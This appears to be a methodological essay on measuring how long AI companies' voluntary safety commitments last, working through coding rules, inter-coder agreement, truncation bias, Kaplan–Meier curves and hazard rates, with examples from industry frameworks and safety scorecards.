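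A company may also hold back a model for reasons other than restraint. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had no plans to release an internal model called Model 2. The company explained that it routinely trains exploratory models that it never intends to release, and its staff were using this one heavily.

Alongside the list of endings, coders can keep a second log of each time the condition in a promise comes up, recording whether the company kept the promise, broke it or disputed that it applied. Based on OpenAI's own account, its handling of Astra would be logged as a promise kept. xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 would be logged as a disputed breach. Anthropic's November pause belongs in a separate list of voluntary restraint unless coders can find a promise that required it. None of these entries should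 cancel an ending recorded elsewhere, but the log shows how many times promises were tested, which coders need to calculate a breach rate.

### Whether an open revision breaks a promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, started an argument over whether a company breaks a promise by openly changing it and explaining why. In its announcement, which Zhu quotes, Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher risk levels. It wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable", and it separately set out what it thought the whole industry should do.

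Gallagher reports further reasons from two senior figures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that the company could not sensibly bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky thought the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a capability could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But if he is right about the pressure, a promise that is too damaging to keep can distort the tests that are supposed to trigger it.

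Defenders can also point out that the policy always allowed revisions. Critics answer that Anthropic gained from the impression that it was bound. Employees had cited the pause commitment when outsiders doubted the company, and people had relied on it when deciding whether to support or join Anthropic. The promise was also supposed to hold under competitive pressure, so that pressure is a poor excuse for dropping it. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Some critics thought Anthropic was right to drop an unworkable promise, and preferred an open change to a quiet one, but still held that it had broken its word.

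If a commitment describes a company's current plans, revising it for good reasons is routine. But if it limits what the company may do later, such a revision breaks the commitment, even though the reasons may excuse the break.

Both sides agree that Anthropic had a duty to pause alone before 24 February 2026 but not afterward, so an analyst can date the ending without resolving their disagreement. Coders can record that the commitment ended by revision, and note separately whether the company announced the change and gave reasons.

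Exempting revisions that companies openly justify would distort the count. Anthropic explained its February 2026 change at length, but Zhu found no mention of the October 2024 softening in the company's account of that revision. The smaller 2024 change would therefore count as an ending, while the larger 2026 change would not. Companies could also remove any ending from the count by publishing a blog post justifying it. California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to justify material changes, so an exemption would remove many endings from 2026 onward and make the rate appear to fall.

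The drawback of including these revisions is that the hazard measures how long promises last, not how honest companies are. A rising hazard would show that promises had become less durable, but a charge of bad faith would also require the notes on announcements and reasons.

### Codebooks, coders and agreement

The team needs to settle the rules before anyone codes the data. It can draft a codebook, test it on a few documents that it will leave out of the study, revise it, and then freeze and publish it. Rules that look complete usually have gaps, which the test can reveal. Zhu's first pass raised six questions that the original codebook had not settled. If the team has to change a rule after the freeze, it should log the change and report the results under both the old and new rules.

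At least two people should then code every item without seeing each other's answers. As far as possible, they should also be blind to the date and the company, because someone who expects acceleration may read a 2026 revision more harshly than a 2024 one. An assistant can remove names and dates and show each pair of passages in random order, so that coders judge which is more binding without knowing which is newer. Coders will still recognize some passages from company jargon, and well-known episodes such as the Astra slowdown are harder to disguise.

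The share of items on which two coders agree can be misleading, since they will often agree by chance when one answer is much more common than the other. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the share of items on which the coders disagree, and D_e is the share on which they would disagree by chance, given how often each answer occurs. Alpha is 1 when the coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

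Two coders can agree on most commitments and still have a low Krippendorff's alpha if few commitments have ended. Suppose they judge 100 commitments and agree on 94, of which 4 have ended and 90 are in force. Only 14 of their 200 answers are "ended", so two answers drawn at random would differ 13% of the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.06/0.13, or about 0.54. Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions is 0.667. If the coders had instead agreed on 47 endings and 47 commitments in force, with the same 6 disagreements, alpha would be 0.88. One of Zhu's checks had a similar gap, with 93% agreement and an alpha of 0.43.

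Endings are rare, so a study of commitments will probably resemble the first example. In that case, a low alpha means that the coders can't reliably recognise the events the study is counting. The remedy is to clarify the codebook, code a fresh sample, and report the agreement from before the coders discussed their differences.

Even good coders will leave some cases open, which is why the results should appear under both rules:

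| Event | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Removal, or a breach that the company does not dispute | Ending | Ending |
| Partial weakening, or a change in both directions | Ending | Ending only if the central duty is gone |
| Disputed breach | Ending | No ending |
| Missed deadline | Ending on the deadline | Ending after a fixed grace period |
| Coders still disagree | Ending if either coder finds one | Ending only if both do |
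| Fulfilment, or an equally demanding law | No ending | No ending |

If the hazard rises under both rules, the finding doesn't depend on how the team defined an ending. If it rises only under the lenient rule, the most likely explanation is late dating, and the team should check how many of the recent endings began as weakenings years earlier. If it rises only under the strict rule, companies may have begun to soften promises faster without yet giving up their central duties, or coders may have become quicker to notice small edits.

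## Building a list that is not made of failures

Clear rules for deciding when a commitment has ended are of little use if the list contains only commitments that have ended. A table from March 2026 illustrates the problem. It lists lifetimes of about 16 years for the Giving Pledge (a promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth), 9 to 11 years for OpenAI's nonprofit charter, and 1 to 2 years for the White House commitments. The conclusion drawn from it is that commitments are being abandoned faster.

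Most of the shrinkage in how long promises last comes from listing only those that failed. A promise made in July 2023 and listed as failed in March 2026 can't have lasted more than two years and eight months. Any White House pledge from July 2023 that lasts 20 years won't appear in such tables until 2043. The Giving Pledge, by contrast, had almost 16 years in which to fail.

| Promise | Made in | Longest possible life by March 2026 | Life in the table |
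|---|---|---|---|
| Giving Pledge | 2010 | about 16 years | about 16 years |
| OpenAI's nonprofit charter | 2015 | about 10 years | 9 to 11 years |
| White House commitments | 2023 | under 3 years | 1 to 2 years |

The three promises also differ in kind, so their lifetimes would probably have differed even if all three dated from the same year. The Giving Pledge is a moral promise by individuals, who can fulfil it in their wills. OpenAI's charter concerned a single organisation's legal structure, which is slow to change. The White House commitments are eight voluntary items that rival companies can stop following without telling anyone.

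### Why recent failures look short-lived

Imagine that companies break their promises at a constant rate and that the average promise lasts five years. Nothing about the companies changes over time. Someone then makes a list of the promises that have already failed:

| Years since the promise was made | Share that has failed | Average life of those that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 96% | 4.3 years |
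| 10 | 86% | 3.4 years |
| 3 | 45% | 1.4 years |
| 1 | 18% | 0.5 years |

The lifetimes shrink by a factor of nine although every promise was equally durable. If *m* is the mean life of all promises and *c* is the number of years since a group of them was made, the average life of those that have failed is

m − c·e^(−c/m) / (1 − e^(−c/m))

We can derive this by splitting the three-year-old promises into those that have failed and those still in force. The share still in force is e^(−3/5), or 55%. Under a constant hazard, an old promise has the same expected time left as a new one, so the promises still in force will last 3 + 5 = 8 years on average. Since the average for all the promises is five years, the 45% that failed must have lasted only about 1.4 years on average.

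For recent promises, the average life of the failures is close to half of *c*, whatever the true mean life. If promises lasted 50 years on average instead of five, the failed promises made three years ago would have an average life of 1.49 years instead of 1.35, only seven weeks longer.

The same thing happens with diseases. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) gives the example of a list of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March could have survived for two weeks and still be on the list, but someone whose symptoms began on 31 March would be on it only if they died within five days. The later patients would seem to have died faster even if the disease had not changed.

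### What a correction can recover

These are all cases of right truncation, and statisticians developed much of the theory for it during the AIDS epidemic. Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola (1988), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS*, studied people who caught the virus from blood transfusions. Nobody knew how many people the transfusions had infected, because researchers learned only of those who had already become ill. A list of broken promises has the same gap if nobody counted the promises companies made.

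The correction accounts for the fact that each promise had to fail in time to make the list. Let f(t) be the probability density of a life of *t* years, and F(c) the chance of failing within *c* years. The analyst divides each promise's density by its chance of failing in time, giving f(t)/F(c), and finds the distribution of lifetimes that makes the whole list most probable. For the three-year-old promises above, F(c) is 0.45.

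*Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* (Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues, 2014) tested the correction on simulated drug reactions with a constant hazard of 0.05. In the hardest scenario, only a quarter of reactions would occur within the longest observation period. With 100 recorded reactions, ignoring the truncation gave an average estimate of about 0.55, 11 times the true value. Raising the number to 500 did not help. The corrected estimate averaged 0.08 with 100 reactions and 0.057 with 500, but with 100 the calculation failed to find an answer in 224 of 1,000 attempts.

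The correction is fragile when the promises are recent. If promises were made three years ago and those that failed lasted 1.35 years on average, the corrected mean life is five years. If they lasted 1.45 years, it is 15 years. At 1.5 years or more, the correction gives no finite answer. With 20 failures, chance alone would typically shift the average by about 0.19 years, which is more than the gap between 1.35 and 1.5.

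These calculations also assume that the hazard is constant. Without an assumption about the shape of the distribution, a list of failures can show only how the failures within its time window are spread out. Take again the companies that make 100 promises every January and break 10% of those in force each year. After three years, the list of failures is:

| Promises made in | Failed in their first year | Failed in their second year | Failed in their third year |
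|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Year 2 | 10 | 9 | not yet possible |
| Year 3 | 10 | not yet possible | not yet possible |

Of the 56 failures, 30 (54%) came in a promise's first year. That share is too high because the newest promises had no chance to fail later. The correction works backwards, starting with the oldest promises, the only ones that could have failed in their third year. Of their 27 failures, 19 (70%) came in the first two years. Among promises at least two years old, 20 of the 38 failures within two years (53%) came in the first. Multiplying the two shares gives 37%, the corrected share of failures within three years that happen in the first year.

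Suppose instead that the companies had made only 27 promises each January and broken all of them within three years. The list would be the same, but the hazard would climb from 37% to 53% to 100% as promises aged, instead of staying at 10% a year. Kalbfleisch and Lawless described this problem in 1989 for the AIDS data, from which they could not reliably estimate how many people the transfusions had infected or how long the disease typically took to appear.

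An assumption about the shape gives an answer, but the answer depends heavily on the assumption. Seaman and colleagues applied several corrected models to 304 early COVID-19 deaths in England. The average time from symptoms to death was 7.1 days in the raw data, but 19 to 36 days under one type of model, depending on how they fitted it. Across all the models, the estimated share of eventual deaths that would take more than 30 days ranged from 21% to 88%. The raw average was clearly too low, but they could not tell from the data by how much.

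Comparing only promises that failed within a year is almost useless without the number of promises made, even though promises from 2023 and 2024 have both had a full year in which to fail. Doubling the hazard barely changes when first-year failures occur. If the hazard is 0.1 per year, 51% of them come in the first six months, and if it is 0.2, 52% do.

Counting every safety commitment is much better than correcting a list of abandoned ones, and it is possible because commitments are public from the first day. The AIDS researchers couldn't count every infection because infections are invisible when they happen.

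### Unnoticed breaches and forgotten promises

The number of breaches on a list is the number that happened multiplied by the share that someone noticed. If companies broke 40 commitments every year, and observers noticed a quarter of them in 2023 and three quarters in 2026, the recorded number would triple from 10 to 30. The list alone would not show that the increase came from better detection.

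Some efforts to track AI companies are recent. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much companies disclose about their models, began in October 2023, and the Future of Life Institute began grading companies in December 2024. The tools for finding disclosures have also improved. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that AI agents made it meaningfully easier to find what companies had disclosed, although staff still had to review everything the agents found.

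Scrutiny does not always grow, though. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute noted that two websites tracking AI companies' safety work, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, had last been updated in September 2025. Recent breaches may also take months to come to light, which would make the latest period look better than it was. Epidemiologists can deal with reporting delays by leaving out the most recent data. Seaman and colleagues dropped the last four days of deaths because only about 80% are reported within four days. A test of safety commitments might have to leave out several months.

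The best protection against changing scrutiny is to search every year's records with the same method. If a team uses AI agents to look for breaches in 2026, it should use the same agents to search the archives from 2023. This prevents better tools from creating a false trend, but it can't find breaches that left no public trace.

Memory also distorts a list, because people looking for broken promises think of famous ones. A promise from 2010 is more likely to be famous today if it lasted a long time. People have mostly forgotten the promises that companies made in 2010 and dropped in 2011, but they still remember short-lived promises from 2023. A list made from memory will therefore tend to combine long-lived old promises with short-lived new ones, which adds to the effect of truncation.

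### How cases enter existing lists

ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* collects "inconsistent statements, shifting baseline tactics, and promises broken" by AI companies and their leaders. ControlAI, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, pairs each statement with later conduct that conflicts with it. One entry sets Anthropic's stated intention not to advance the state of the art against its release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic advertised as beating competitors. The collection is a good place to find possible breaches, but it includes only inconsistencies, so the failure rate is 100% by design. Some entries show a change of opinion rather than a broken commitment, such as the one that places Sam Altman's earlier warning that AI could mean "lights out for all of us" beside his later, milder predictions.

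A better starting point is AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman with a page that lists companies' commitments, whether or not they were kept. The main weakness is that the page covers commitments relevant to safety and extreme risks "or otherwise notable", and readers are asked to report any that are missing. A reader is more likely to notice a missing commitment after a company breaks it. An analyst could check for this by comparing the date each commitment was added to the page with the date it ended.

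The Midas Project's log of policy changes records edits, which can strengthen a promise as well as weaken it, so the log isn't made up only of failures. But it leaves out documents that never change and promises that a company breaks without editing the text. To calculate a rate, an analyst would also need the full list of documents the project watches and the date it started watching each one.

The original signatories of the Seoul commitments form a cleaner group because they all agreed to the same text on the same day, before anyone knew which of them would follow it. A list of signatories also reveals companies that never published the framework they promised, which a log of edits would miss because there was no document to edit. In July 2025, five months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute was still urging the Chinese company Zhipu AI to publish its framework. A year later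 the company, by then called Z.ai, still had not published one. Because the original signatories all started together, this group can't show whether later promises are less durable.

### The White House compliance study

The most careful study of a complete group of signatories is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scored all 16 companies that had signed, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by 31 December 2024. Two of them independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

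The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company had kept its word, not that the company had broken it. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish such evidence, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Other scores are probably too generous. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, but many companies earned their points only because they made no audio or image models. Companies could also earn a point for a helpful step even if they did something elsewhere that contradicted it. Meta, for example, received credit for working with child-protection organisations, although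 encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores fall with each round of signing, but this doesn't show that newer promises are weaker, because both the companies and the text of the commitments changed between rounds. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, those that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%, and Apple scored 13%. The first group included most of the leading developers, while the second included firms such as Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues think the first group scored higher because its business practices fitted the commitments better. The July commitments covered models more powerful than the industry's current best, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best.

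The study also casts doubt on the figure of 1 to 2 years in the March 2026 table. The first companies to sign had public evidence for more than two thirds of the indicators about 17 months later. Some companies had kept some of the White House commitments, and for others the evidence was missing, so there was no single moment at which the commitments as a whole failed.

The study can't provide a hazard because it scored companies at only one point in time. A score of zero doesn't show whether a company stopped following a practice in 2024 or never started. Wang and colleagues published all 480 scores with their justifications, so another team could apply the same criteria later. An indicator that went from one to zero would then be a possible ending, although the team would still have to check whether the company had stopped the practice or only stopped publishing evidence of it.

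### Scorecards over time

Repeated scorecards might seem to solve this problem. The Future of Life Institute has published four, beginning with its *AI Safety Index 2024*. That index averages the reviewers' grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A and zero is an F.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
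| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Zhipu AI / Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Average of these six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| Average of all companies graded | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The average score for all companies dropped from 1.56 to 1.27 in the latest edition. About two fifths of that drop came from adding Mistral, which scored 0.33. The average for the six companies graded in every edition fell only from 1.74 to 1.63, which was still higher than in 2024.

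Even the scores for the same six companies aren't strictly comparable, because the indicators changed. For the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute dropped two tests of how well models resist attack and added three indicators on voluntary commitments. One was whether a company had endorsed the institute's own October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could score badly on that indicator without changing its behaviour or breaking a promise. In July 2026 the institute added indicators on serious safety incidents and military use.

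The reviewers changed too. Of the seven people on the first panel, only David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell served on all four panels. Reviewers choose how much weight to give each indicator, and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate the trend for those four reviewers alone. The institute could do so and publish the averages.

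The grades also don't measure whether companies keep their promises. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, even though the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in the same period, which the July 2026 edition criticised. A framework can improve in other respects while losing its most demanding commitment. Axios reported that edition as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode, based on the companies' retreat from their pledges to pause. The grades alone would not have supported that conclusion, since Anthropic's overall score changed by 0.01.

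The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows a larger apparent reversal, but its methods changed with each edition. Its average score out of 100 rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. In 2023 the researchers used information that companies had already made public. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. In 2025 the researchers substantially revised the indicators, graded several companies for the first time, and gathered the information themselves for six companies that had not prepared reports.

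It helps to look only at companies graded in both 2024 and 2025. Wan and colleagues report that Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Meta and Mistral account for 66 of the 93 points lost, so the decline was not uniform. Mistral was also one of the companies that submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025. That is arguably a real loss of transparency, but it doesn't show that Mistral withdrew 37 points' worth of information.

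The best evidence of a real decline comes from comparing the same company's disclosures of the same information in different years. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model and the resulting carbon emissions, but in 2025 it didn't. An analyst could look for similar cases among the indicators whose definitions stayed the same. Such a case would count as the end of a commitment only if the company had promised to keep disclosing the information.

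### Steps for building the list

1. Write an entry rule that someone could have applied on the day a company made the commitment. "Every commitment in a safety framework published by a Seoul signatory" is a good rule. "Important promises" is a bad one, because an analyst may decide that a promise was important after seeing it fail. "Promises by the leading AI companies" is also risky if it means the companies that lead today. Inflection was among the first seven to sign the White House commitments, but it would be missing from a list based on current rankings.

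2. Set a date after which no new commitments can enter, and a later date on which observation stops. If entry closes at the end of 2025 and observation at the end of 2026, every commitment that lasts will have at least a year of follow-up.

3. Go through the original documents and include every commitment that meets the rule, however dull. Zhu's collection of framework versions does this for one kind of document. News stories can help to find breaches later, but they should not decide which commitments enter the list.

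4. Have two people search independently, and use the overlap to estimate how much they missed. Suppose the first finds 80 commitments, the second finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. The second person found 48 of the first person's 80, or 60%. If that person also found 60% of all commitments, there are about 100 in total. Together the two found 92, so about eight are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both people will tend to find the same well-known promises.

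5. Record when each commitment was made and when the team began to follow it. Because of delayed entry, a promise from 2023 that joined the list in 2025 should add no commitment-years for the time before it joined. The exception is a team that reconstructs the full 2023 list from archives, which can count from the start.

6. Search for endings in the same way in every year and for every company. If a company closes or stops publishing, keep its commitments on the list up to the last date on which their status was clear. Deleting them would erase the years in which they held.

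7. Keep every commitment that is still in force, with the date on which someone last checked it. A promise last checked in June 2026 counts as in force until June, even if the team does its analysis in December.

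## Estimating how long commitments last when many are still in force

Most commitments on a fair list will still be in force, so an analyst has to estimate lifetimes from records that stop partway. The methods are easiest to follow on a list short enough to work through by hand. Here are eight invented commitments, with the number of years a team followed each one after a company made it:

| Commitment | Years followed | Status at the last check |
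|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | Ended |
| B | 1.3 | In force |
| C | 1.6 | Ended |
| D | 2.0 | In force |
| E | 2.4 | Ended |
| F | 2.6 | In force |
| G | 3.0 | In force |
| H | 3.2 | In force |

Simple averages give the wrong answer. Commitments A, C and E lasted 1.7 years on average, but that figure leaves out the five that have held, which is the right-truncation problem again. Averaging all eight gives 2.15 years, but this counts the other five as having ended on the day someone last checked them.

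### The Kaplan–Meier curve

The usual way to estimate a survival curve from such a list is the Kaplan–Meier method. At each ending, the analyst finds the share of the risk set that did not end and multiplies it by the shares from all earlier endings. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), written for cancer researchers, explains that each patient stays in the risk set for as long as the researchers know that the event has not happened.

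| Age in years | In the risk set | Ends | Share that gets through | Survival curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8 | A | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 1.6 | 6 | C | 5/6 | 0.875 × 5/6 = 0.729 |
| 2.4 | 4 | E | 3/4 | 0.729 × 3/4 = 0.547 |

All eight commitments are in force when A ends, so the curve drops to 7/8. B's record stops at 1.3 years, so B counts in the first step but not in the second, when only six commitments remain. D's record also stops before E ends, so D doesn't count in that step.

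An estimated 55% of commitments last longer than 2.4 years. The share still in force is higher, at five out of eight (62.5%), because it counts B and D as reaching 2.4 years, which nobody has observed yet.

The curve then stays at 0.547 until the record ends at 3.2 years. This part of the curve is not very reliable because it is based only on F, G and H. A standard 95% confidence interval for the share of commitments surviving past 2.4 years is 14% to 83%. Clark and colleagues suggest ending the plot before the end of follow-up, where the confidence limits are often too wide to interpret.

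The median lifetime is the age at which the curve falls to 50%. The curve for this list never falls that far, so the result should be reported as "median not reached". If F had ended at 2.6 years, the curve would have dropped to 0.36 and the median would have been 2.6 years. That median would look like a firm finding, even though it depended on one additional ending.

### The rate and its margin of error

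The eight commitments have been in force for a combined 17.2 years. Three have ended, so the estimated hazard is 3/17.2, or 0.17 a year. If the hazard is constant, the mean life is one divided by the hazard, or 5.7 years. That is more than three times the 1.7-year average for the three that ended.

An exact 95% interval for the rate comes from the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of events when events occur independently at a steady rate. The lower limit corresponds to 0.62 expected endings, where the chance of three or more is 2.5%. The upper limit corresponds to 8.77 expected endings, where the chance of three or fewer is 2.5%. Dividing both by 17.2 years gives an interval from 0.04 to 0.51 endings a year, so the mean life could be from 2 to 28 years.

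More follow-up narrows the interval even if the rate stays the same, as *Calculating and Comparing the Annualized Relapse Rate and Estimating the Confidence Interval* explains for relapses in neurological disease. With 30 endings in 172 commitment-years, the rate would still be 0.17, but the interval would run from 0.12 to 0.25. The formula assumes that the endings are independent. If C and E ended in the same revision of one company's framework, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

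The half-life is the time by which half of all commitments will have ended. A constant hazard of 0.17 gives a half-life of 4.0 years, but the team has not followed any commitment for that long, so this figure assumes that the hazard stays constant beyond the observed period. Fitting the Weibull curve to the same list gives a half-life of 3.1 years with a rising hazard (*k* = 2) and 7.1 years with a falling one (*k* = 0.5). The falling hazard fits the three endings less well, but they don't show whether the hazard is constant or rising. Anyone who quotes a half-life should therefore also give the assumed shape of the hazard.

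### Commitments that join the list late

So far, the team has followed every commitment from the day a company made it. Suppose instead that the team found G and H only when they were two years old. Because of this delayed entry, G and H don't belong in the risk set at 1.1 or 1.6 years.

The risk sets change from eight, six and four commitments to six, four and four, so the survival curve becomes 5/6, then 0.625, then 0.469. Total observation time falls by four commitment-years to 13.2, which raises the rate from 0.17 to 3/13.2, or 0.23 a year. The median is now 2.4 years. An analyst who ignored the late start would overestimate how long commitments last.

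Delayed entry also makes the start of the curve unreliable. If the team had been following only A at 1.1 years and had found the others later, the curve would drop to zero when A ended and stay there. In that case, it is better to start the curve at an age when the risk set is reasonably large and report survival only among commitments that had reached that age.

Anthropic's compliance framework, the separate document it wrote for California's law, is a real example. According to Zhu, its changelog lists versions dated 19 December 2025 and 2 March, 8 June and 24 July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from its portal. The changelog mentions revised risk tiers in March and June, but an outsider with only the July version can't see which commitments ended in those seven months. Commitments in that document should enter the risk set on 24 July, even if Anthropic made some of them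 in December.

### Endings between two versions

The date of a change in wording is clear if the company publishes a dated revision, but less clear if it replaces the file without saying so. Meta's framework is dated 3 February 2025, but Zhu found a changed file from 28 March with the same version number. Meta had deleted a few words from the statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only match the most capable ones available. The original scope ended at some point in the 53 days between those dates.

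In the invented list, suppose the team compared documents from when E was 1.8 and 2.4 years old, and found E only in the earlier one. If E ended before D's record stopped at 2.0 years, the risk set had five commitments when E ended, and the curve ends at 0.583. If E ended later, the curve still ends at 0.547. The rate is between 0.174 and 0.181, depending on when E ended.

A formal method uses the probability that E ended between 1.8 and 2.4 years, rather than a single date. With a constant hazard, it gives a rate of 0.178. Placing the ending at the midpoint, 2.1 years, gives the same answer to three decimal places. Midpoints work well when the gaps are short compared with the lifetimes. A gap of 53 days hardly matters for a hazard measured per year, but a breach noticed only in an annual review could be almost a year old. Coders should store the earliest and latest possible dates for each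 ending so that an analyst can rerun the estimate with every ending as early and as late as possible.

### Companies that fall silent

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that censoring is uninformative. In Clark and colleagues' terms, patients who drop out must be as likely to have a later event as those who stay. This assumption is reasonable when a record stops because the study ended, but doubtful when a company stopped publishing evidence about a promise, since it may have stopped because it was no longer keeping the promise.

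Corporate climate targets show how much this can matter. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang followed 1,041 firms with emissions targets due in 2020. They found that 633 had met their targets and 88 had failed, but they could find no outcome for the other 320.

| Assumption about the 320 silent firms | Share of firms that failed |
|---|---|
| They all met their targets | 8% |
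| They failed as often as the firms that reported | 12% |
| They all failed | 39% |

An analyst who treats silence as uninformative gets the figure in the middle row, which is probably too low. Lu and colleagues found 12 news articles carrying firms' press releases about targets that had been met, but no press releases about missed targets. Firms were evidently more willing to publicise success than failure. Only three of the 88 failures received any media coverage, so searching the news would not have filled the gap.

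Still, a company that says nothing about a practice may not have dropped it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that some changes in these documents may affect only what a company discloses, not what it does internally.

Suppose B and D on the invented list belong to companies that fell silent, and both commitments would now be 3.2 years old. If both ended when the companies fell silent, there are five endings in 17.2 commitment-years, or 0.29 per year, and 37.5% of commitments last past 2.4 years. If both are still in force, there are three endings in 20.3 commitment-years, or 0.15 per year, and 62.5% last past 2.4 years. The ordinary estimates of 0.17 and 55% lie between these. With two silent companies out of eight, the highest plausible rate is almost twice the lowest, even before accounting for sampling error.

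The exception is a promise to publish something. If a company promised a safety report with every release and then released a model without one, the missing report is itself a breach.

### Promises that companies fulfil or laws replace

A commitment can also leave the list because the company fulfilled it or a law replaced it. Suppose B and D left for these reasons. The rate of abandonment is still three in 17.2 commitment-years, because either commitment could have been abandoned at any time until it left.

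A survival curve that ends at 0.547 means that companies would abandon 45% of promises within 2.4 years if promises could never be fulfilled or replaced. This is not the share they actually abandon, because the Kaplan–Meier method treats B and D as though they were still in force and might yet be abandoned.

To find the share that companies actually abandon, an analyst has to count every kind of exit. Just before each abandonment, the analyst takes the share of all commitments still in force, divides it by the number in the risk set, and adds the result to a running total. On this list the steps are simple. Each commitment is an eighth of the total, and the status of all eight at 2.4 years is known:

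| Outcome by 2.4 years | Commitments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | A, C, E | 37.5% |
| Fulfilled or replaced by law | B, D | 25% |
| Still in force | F, G, H | 37.5% |

The rate is the better figure for judging whether companies have become less reliable, and the 37.5% is the better one for estimating how many of today's promises will be abandoned. The two methods can give very different results for promises with a deadline, because many of those promises succeed, as 61% of the emissions targets did.

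### Cohorts with no endings

When commitments are new, often none of them has ended yet. Suppose that companies make ten commitments in January 2026 and that all ten are still in force at the end of September. Dividing zero endings by about 7.5 commitment-years gives an estimated rate of zero. That estimate is not credible, and calculating the mean life would require dividing by zero. *Practical Bayesian Analysis for Failure Time Data Best Practice* describes this problem in tests where no equipment fails.

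Even if no commitments have ended, the data give an upper bound on the rate of endings. If the true rate is *r* and the team has followed the commitments for *T* commitment-years, the chance of seeing no endings is e^(−rT). This chance falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3, so the upper 95% bound on the rate is about 3/*T*. *Missing data as data* credits a version of this "rule of three", with the number of cases in place of *T*, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

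For the ten new commitments, the bound is 3/7.5, or 0.40 a year. That is more than twice the 0.17 estimated for the older list, so nine months without an ending doesn't show that the new commitments will last longer. The team would need 17 commitment-years without an ending just to bring the bound down to 0.17.

When a drug trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they followed for how long. Both questions also apply to AI companies' safety commitments. A bound on the rate of recorded breaches doesn't limit the rate of actual breaches if nobody outside the company could have noticed one.

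The bound also fails when one decision can end many commitments at once. Meta added 57 commitments to its framework on 7 April 2026. If none of them had ended by early December, they would have contributed about 38 commitment-years, giving a bound of 0.08 a year. But Meta could rewrite all 57 in a single revision. If we instead count them as one framework followed for eight months, the bound is about 4.5 revisions a year, which is so high that it rules out almost nothing.

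The analyst must choose the cohort before knowing whether any of its commitments have ended. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA had each published only one labelled version of their frameworks when Zhu collected them. Together these frameworks had been in force for more than eight years. Because the group includes only companies that had not issued a revision, that total can't show that such companies revise their frameworks less than once every two years. The calculation must also include the companies that did revise.

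### Fragile and sturdy commitments

All these estimates describe an average commitment, but commitments differ a great deal. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 of the 69 commitments that Zhu traced from the previous version of its policy. Microsoft did the same to nine of 40 that month. How long a commitment lasts may also depend on its subject. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House commitments, the average score for protecting model weights was far below the overall average.

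As the earlier example of fragile and permanent commitments showed, the hazard of a mixed group can fall with age because the fragile ones leave first. If *w* is the fragile share of the commitments still in force, the pooled hazard is

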